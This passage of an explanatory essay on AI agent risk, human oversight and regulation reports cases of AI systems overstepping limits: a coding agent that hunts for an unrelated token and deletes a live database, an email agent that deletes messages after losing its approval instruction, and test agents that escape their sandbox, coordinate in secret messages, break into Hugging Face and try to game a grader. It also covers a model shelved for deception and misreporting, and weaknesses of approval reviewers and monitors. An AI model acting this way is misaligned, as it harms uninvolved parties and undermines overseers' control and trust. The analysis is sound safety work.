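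There would also be three levels of review: none, a person who sees only the agent's own explanation, and a person with independent information and plenty of time. Researchers would assign reviewers at random and not tell them which model they were checking. The form of review matters because it affects people too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one by one allowed 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, while those who had first written their own permission rules allowed 67 per cent of the ones that still reached them.

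For every run, the researchers would record what the agent attempted, whether the reviewer stopped it and how serious the result was. If they counted only the harm, an agent that tried to delete everything but lacked permission would look as safe as one that never tried. They would also need to vary how realistic the tasks looked, to see whether good behaviour disappeared when the agent had less reason to suspect a test.

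The most informative result would show how capability and review affect each other. The table gives three invented sets of results, in harmful events per 1,000 runs, for agents with the same permissions and safety training.

| Possible finding | Smaller model, no review | Smaller model, reviewed | Larger model, no review | Larger model, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters most | 10 | 8 | 50 | 40 |
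| Review matters most | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Review works until capability outgrows it | 50 | 2 | 60 | 30 |

Testing only the smaller model would not distinguish the last two findings. Comparing the models only without review would show almost no effect of capability in the last row, and would not reveal that the larger model gets past the reviewers far more often.

An experiment with four models, three levels of permission and three of review would have 36 combinations. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 5 per cent rate of misbehaviour from a 10 per cent rate, researchers would need about 430 runs of each combination, or roughly 15,500 in total, which is fewer than the number of agents in Vaid's experiments. Human reviewers would be the main expense. They would check two-thirds of the runs, which would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. The experiment would still be far too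 small to measure harms that happen once in a million runs, and researchers would have to repeat it as models improved.

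## What happened when AI agents were given real access

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms, in nine seconds. The company's founder and its hosting provider both published detailed accounts, so the mechanism is unusually clear for an accident during ordinary work.

### The PocketOS database

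According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for testing changes before customers see them, when a login detail did not match. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes, including the one that held the live database.

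The agent had instructions not to run certain destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing enforced them. Railway's website gave anyone who deleted a volume 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied with what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. It does suggest that the rules were in the agent's instructions and that this did not stop the agent from breaking them.

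The data seemed lost because Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered everything within a week. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

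Another customer, who had erased data from inside a database, asked for the same rescue in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, but was less fortunate. Railway's staff answered that the two situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own systems, and the company's snapshots covered that kind of deletion. PocketOS recovered its data partly because its agent happened to delete it that way.

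Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the website did not make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to a type of action, so a token for managing the live project's web addresses might still have been able to delete the project's data.

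In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer reports losing a volume to the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread does not show whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent the command. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the change as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

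This case strongly supports the view that danger lies in missing checks. A delay would have protected the data no matter who sent the command or how intelligent the sender was. But the agent's ability also contributed, because it looked for another way in when its login failed. The ten-line script that deletes old customer records would have stopped with an error at that point.

### An instruction the agent lost

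Two months earlier, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 messages and ignored her when she told it to stop.

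Yue's explanation is that her main inbox, which was much larger than the test one, filled the agent's *context window*, the amount of text a model can work with at one time. The software then compressed the earlier text to make room, a process called *compaction*, and the agent lost her instruction. This is probably right, but she was not certain it was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

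The approval step existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text. If Yue had been able to let the agent read messages but not delete them, that limit would have survived the compaction. The weeks of success on the test inbox were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because a smaller inbox was less likely to fill its context window.

Yue could see what was happening, understood it and had every right to stop it, but the messages she sent from her phone had no effect. She ran to the agent's computer and shut down its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Sterz and colleagues would say that she lacked causal power until she reached the machine. Press reports do not mention whether she recovered the lost messages.

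### The television series that an AI agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start on 22 November. Other outlets repeated the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the story came from unnamed sources, who alleged that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server.

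*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut the whole series, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

Nobody has established that an agent deleted anything, let alone which approval step it missed. On present evidence, the incident does not belong on a list of AI accidents. Both versions include the failed backup, which would have made the deletion just as damaging whoever was responsible.

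### The break-in at Hugging Face

The PocketOS agent and Yue's agent did damage with access that someone had given them or left where they could find it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without having been given access to it.

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, as AISI did in its own test that month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software, reached the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.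 They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. They worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, one of them on contract from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

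The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader for their tasks worked. Many of these tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

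Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. Even so, of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. A few refused, and some argued with the others about particular tactics.

OpenAI says some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information because these might be useful to the group. This is roughly the power-seeking that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It does not establish the catastrophic version of the thesis that Thorstad criticises, since the agents were trying to get a passing grade and many stopped when their runs ended. But they still did serious damage to a company that had nothing to do with the test, even though they had no hostile goal.

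### The people who could have stopped it

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for the response did not understand how significant the messages were.

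Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had itself caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, after an alarm about its own systems.

The responders on 27 June were a human checkpoint two weeks before the break-in. They had an alarm, a correct idea of where the activity came from and plenty of time, but they misjudged what the activity could lead to. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour.

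Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim either. Wijk and colleagues had six days on the premises, and their remit did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they found made mistakes. Their counts of participants are probably sound, but they are less confident about the details than they would be if they had read the records themselves.

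### Access that nobody had granted

A much weaker agent could have deleted PocketOS's database, because the command fits on one line and a badly written script with the same token could have sent it. The break-in at Hugging Face required more capability. The OpenAI agents began with permission to install software from a shared service, and a simple script with that permission would have done only that. To reach Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had given them access to, the agents had to discover previously unknown flaws, combine them, and divide the work among hundreds of separate runs.

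The incident reveals a serious problem with judging danger from permissions alone, because a list of what the agents were allowed to do on 7 July would have included no route to Hugging Face. It is also strong evidence for the weak capability claim. Stix and colleagues expected that far more advanced systems might evade limits on their access, but these agents did so during a routine test.

The Morris worm, a simple program, also entered thousands of computers without permission in 1988, but it could use only the routes Morris had chosen in advance. After OpenAI closed the agents' first route to the internet in early July, the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

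The break-in does not show that capability alone was enough. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which affects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Better-informed responders could also have stopped the test on 27 June. After the incident, OpenAI removed the shared service from the research environment, which is the kind of limit on access that defenders of the checkpoint view recommend. But it was hard to know beforehand that a tool for installing software needed such a limit.

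Some of the damage was also harder to reverse. Railway could restore a deleted volume, and its new delay makes this easier. A delay like that doesn't help once an agent has copied private data to a public page, as some of these agents did, because nobody can be sure who has downloaded it.

### How much freedom people give agents

These cases are known because something went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models.

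Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that spends half an hour rewriting a program, but it would have been too slow to save a database that was lost in nine seconds.

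The longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and did not jump whenever Anthropic released a better model. Autonomy therefore seems to depend partly on how much people trust the agent and what they ask of it, and can increase even while the model stays the same.

Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67 per cent of actions) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent), although complex tasks are probably harder to check afterwards.

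These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but 0.8 per cent of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. The most worrying are those with nobody involved. Across the sample, 27 per cent of actions had no apparent human involvement. If the same share applied to irreversible actions, about 2,200 of them would have had nobody involved. From these two percentages alone, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000, depending on whether companies supervise their riskiest actions more or less closely than others.

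The classification is also uncertain, because Claude judged each action from limited information and often could not tell whether it was real or part of a test. PocketOS shows how hard such a judgement can be. Nobody could have told from the command that deleting the volume was reversible on Railway's website but officially irreversible through its programming interface, or that Railway had another copy.

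A person can also be involved without checking much. Users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an "approval fatigue" that resembles automation bias. This figure does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93 requests in 100 if those 93 were harmless. The measure that matters is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that users refuse.

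Anthropic tested an automated reviewer that can replace the user's approval. The reviewer blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using, but it also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the miss rate could be higher still for actions that are hard to recognise. Anthropic concludes that the reviewer is much better than no approval but may be worse than careful approval by a person. The reviewer is designed to block, among other things, an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other access tokens, as the PocketOS agent did.

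Cursor, whose tool PocketOS was using, has a similar reviewer. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of conversations. Customers can use these numbers to estimate how often the tool will interrupt them, but not how many harmful actions get through.

### What incident counts leave out

Independent databases collect reports of AI accidents from many companies, so their coverage is broader than any one company's data, but their entries are only as good as the reports behind them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway later restored the data. The databases also differ on whether Yue's emails were deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue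 OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes hundreds of deleted messages, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. A researcher who counted only completed harm would include or exclude the case depending on which entry they read.

News coverage adds another bias. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports below the headline that TV4 found human error, but then tells the story as though an AI agent had deleted the series. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the first day. Accidents without an AI angle may get no coverage at all. The same command deleted a Railway customer's volume on 13 April and PocketOS's volume on 24 April, but the first loss led to a support thread while the second made international news.

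A simple formula shows why this matters:

reported incidents = uses × incident rate × share reported

Suppose that AI agents do 10 million tasks a year and simple scripts do 100 million, and that each causes one accident per 100,000 tasks. The agents cause 100 accidents and the scripts 1,000. If half the agents' accidents are recorded in a database but only one in 100 of the scripts' accidents is, the database will contain 50 agent accidents and 10 script accidents. Agents will look five times as dangerous as scripts, although the two are equally dangerous per task and the scripts caused ten times as many accidents.

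Without the number of uses, or *denominator*, it is also hard to interpret trends or compare models. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy counted 92 incidents in an AI accident database, while Yue's case is number 1,542 in the AI Incident Database. Agents may have become more dangerous over that time, but people also use AI far more and write about it more. At Hugging Face, the research model accounted for 95 per cent of the agents involved, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Without knowing how many ran on each, we can't tell how much more likely the research model's agents were to be involved.

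Even the numerator depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or 700, one for each agent that took part. Counting it and Yue's inbox as one incident each gives a total of two, which is not a useful measure of harm.

Incident counts cannot show whether capable agents cause more harm per task than weak ones, or how much difference an approval step makes. But a single well-described incident can show that a particular failure is possible, and often provides enough detail to fix it. Railway, for example, added its 48-hour delay without needing to know how many databases agents had deleted.

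Companies' logs could fill some of the gaps, because they can record how many actions an agent takes and which ones a check stops. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

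However, a company that publishes a long account of its failures can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

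## How laws and company policies rank AI systems by risk

Lawmakers and companies have had to rank AI systems by danger, even though incident counts are too incomplete to support a ranking. Some of their rules target the most capable models, while others apply to any system, regardless of capability, whose mistakes could cause someone to lose a job, a benefit or their life.

### Two rankings in one European law

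The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, uses both approaches. For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, it relies on training compute. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or basic calculations, to train it. Engineers estimate that number for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

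Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Training it on 20 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold, so its developer has to test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold after considering its measured abilities, number of users and the tools it can use.

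The Act separately lists uses it treats as high-risk, whatever the size of the model. They include choosing job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets public benefits, and some police and court work. Developers must design systems for these uses so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.

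These duties address information, authority and competence, three of the five conditions for an effective check. The Act does not explicitly require that overseers have enough time. It generally requires independent reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also does not require anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch. Michigan's fraud investigators could have formally met most of these requirements and still repeated their program's error with people's wages.

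| Rule | What brings a system under it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or a Commission decision | 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | The use, such as hiring or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | A safety role in a product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
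| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |

The rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that May to postpone them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The rules based on a compute threshold, which are much easier to put into force, already apply, but the duties to have competent human oversight will not apply for another year.

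Even the oversight duties leave out the simplest systems. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output and excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. Neither the ten-line script that deletes old customer records nor the flight-control program in the Boeing 737 MAX counts as AI under this definition. Michigan's program would be a borderline case, even though decisions about reclaiming benefits are on the list. Other laws partly fill the gap. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, however simple the program. Aircraft and medical devices also have their own safety rules.

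### California's compute line and its human oversight clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers of such models must publish and follow a safety framework, and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

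SB 53 also mentions missing human checkpoints. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is for a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This clause describes a danger but does not require anyone to provide a supervisor, and it applies only to models above the compute threshold.

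The law also lets each developer choose its own safety standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California can penalise a developer for departing from its own framework but not for failing to meet a standard common to all developers. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less risk of a penalty than one with a precise framework.

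California's SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

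Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the compute threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lowering it might not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the break-in would have qualified.

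### Does training compute stand in for capability?

Regulators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas measuring capability requires a finished model and good tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, which should then determine the safeguards a model needs. It also argues that regulators should update the threshold and use other measures alongside it.

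In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the filter has been missing important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He attributes much of this to better algorithms. SB 53 does not count these as frontier models, although some of them advanced the frontier.

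Part of the explanation is *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of final capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that if regulators limited only the first stage, developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment problems.

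Compute is still relevant after Anthropic's disclosure, which covers most, but not all, of the company's 2026 models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the largest ones may still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so omitting later training doesn't explain the low totals.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This expected effect on Anthropic makes its proposal a little more credible. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the change would impose costs on smaller developers and could help richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs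 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks estimates that leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Outsiders have had little way to check such estimates because laboratories usually keep the real numbers secret.

A lower threshold would also cover a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Better algorithms would also make the new threshold outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after, and would fall below 10<sup>25</sup> a few weeks later. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore work for about two years, after which the regulator would have to lower it again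 and inspect still more models, many of them harmless.

### What companies measure instead

Leading developers set their own capability thresholds, based on tests and judgement. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. The table shortens the wording they collected.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: does this against hardened targets without human help | Helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
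| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons. Upper: helps expert teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does all the work itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | AI doubles the rate of AI progress | AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

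OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. A model could exceed OpenAI's threshold but stay below Google DeepMind's if good defences kept the added harm small.

The difference had practical effects in April 2026. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy required no cyber safeguards because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still limited the model to selected organisations. A company can evidently be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then have no written commitment to hold it to.

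Companies don't always take their own wording literally either. Anthropic conceded that on a literal reading of its threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave "significant help" to people working on new biological weapons. It said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well be right, but a threshold that a company can reinterpret after seeing the test results gives weaker protection than one with a fixed test.

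Anthropic has also proposed measures largely unrelated to capability thresholds. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that laboratories report how much of their research AI does, how they divide their compute, and how well they oversee and can interrupt AI agents. The oversight figures would be useful to someone worried about missing human checkpoints, particularly if independent evaluators could verify the figures.

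### From expected harm to a threshold

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company. For misuse, they start from expected harm in a year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this calculation with and without AI for several kinds of attack, then multiply the difference by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can buy access to the model online, lower if the developer vets its customers, and possibly higher if people can download the model and remove its safeguards. It plays a similar role to (1 − *c*) in the earlier formula for harm that gets past a check.

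For example, they assume that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal logins, that a tenth succeed, and that each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. If AI raised the number of attempts by 5 per cent and changed nothing else, the total would rise by $4 billion. Across all types of attack, they estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level.

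These amounts are illustrative, since Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs, fitted them to an uncertain estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, and left out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. They took the $1 billion threshold from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, but their own total adds up many small ones. They are most confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion under any plausible estimate of total cybercrime.

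Their proposed threshold depends on a model's success rate, not on the dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once its success rate on the 32-step attack, using a fixed amount of computing, was distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring at least three successes, for instance, would do more to exclude luck.

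They could not set a threshold for biological weapons because there are almost no real attacks to learn from and no shared test covers every stage of making and using a weapon.

For AI research, they look for a level that all three companies already accept. Doubling the rate of progress for a year adds one extra year of progress. Progressing at five times the normal rate for three months adds the same amount, because it gains four extra years of progress per year for a quarter of a year. They therefore propose a threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher on Anthropic's index than a model the company had released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as normal, below the proposed threshold. Anthropic gained roughly seven extra months of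 progress over those 134 days.

Their calculation combines capability and safeguards, so it can rate the same system as unacceptable if sold to the public but acceptable behind strong controls. Under their assumptions, only internal use was clearly safe enough for the most advanced models. They published this on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its own models, which it had been using internally. The calculation covered only people misusing AI, so it left out agents that attack someone on their own.

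### A model OpenAI shelved for how it behaved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

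OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-6 Astra and withhold its successor depended on testing what the new model tended to do. A compute threshold would not justify treating the two models differently, and neither would a list of high-risk uses, since customers would have used both for the same work. A regulator could have noticed the difference only with OpenAI's test results or the access to run similar tests.

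Capability still affected how much this mattered. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Users have many chances to notice that a model has exceeded its instructions if it asks for guidance every few minutes, but very few if it works alone all afternoon. If the model also misreports what it did, even a careful review afterwards may fail.

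Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking the risk seriously but argues that a private company should not make the decision. A law could require behavioural tests, though it would be harder to write than a compute threshold. Some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so a fixed public test might select for models that recognise it.

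### Rules that require a human decision

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. A weapon may select and attack targets without further human action if it passes testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. The directive exempts some defensive systems from that review if an operator supervises them, because incoming missiles leave little time to respond. Human supervision doesn't always prevent mistakes, and in 2003 a Patriot battery with a human crew shot down a British Tornado.

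Nuclear policy is stricter. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Both commitments apply no matter how capable AI becomes. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 suggest that such commitments are worth having if the people in control have independent sensors and a few minutes to compare the readings, but a promise of human control doesn't guarantee either.

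In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

Anthropic's argument about weapons rested largely on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that the necessary oversight did not exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable. In this argument, the danger comes from a system that isn't good enough at its job, which reverses the usual argument that more capable systems are more dangerous. It also implies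 that the need for a human decision could disappear as models improve.

Amodei objected to surveillance for a different reason. He argued that it was incompatible with democratic values, and a more reliable system would only make it worse. An AI system that correctly identified every person at every protest would be more dangerous to protesters than one that misidentified half of them. The company was therefore asking for human decisions in one case because its models were too weak, and in the other for a ban that would remain however much the models improved.

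### Judging the model or judging its use

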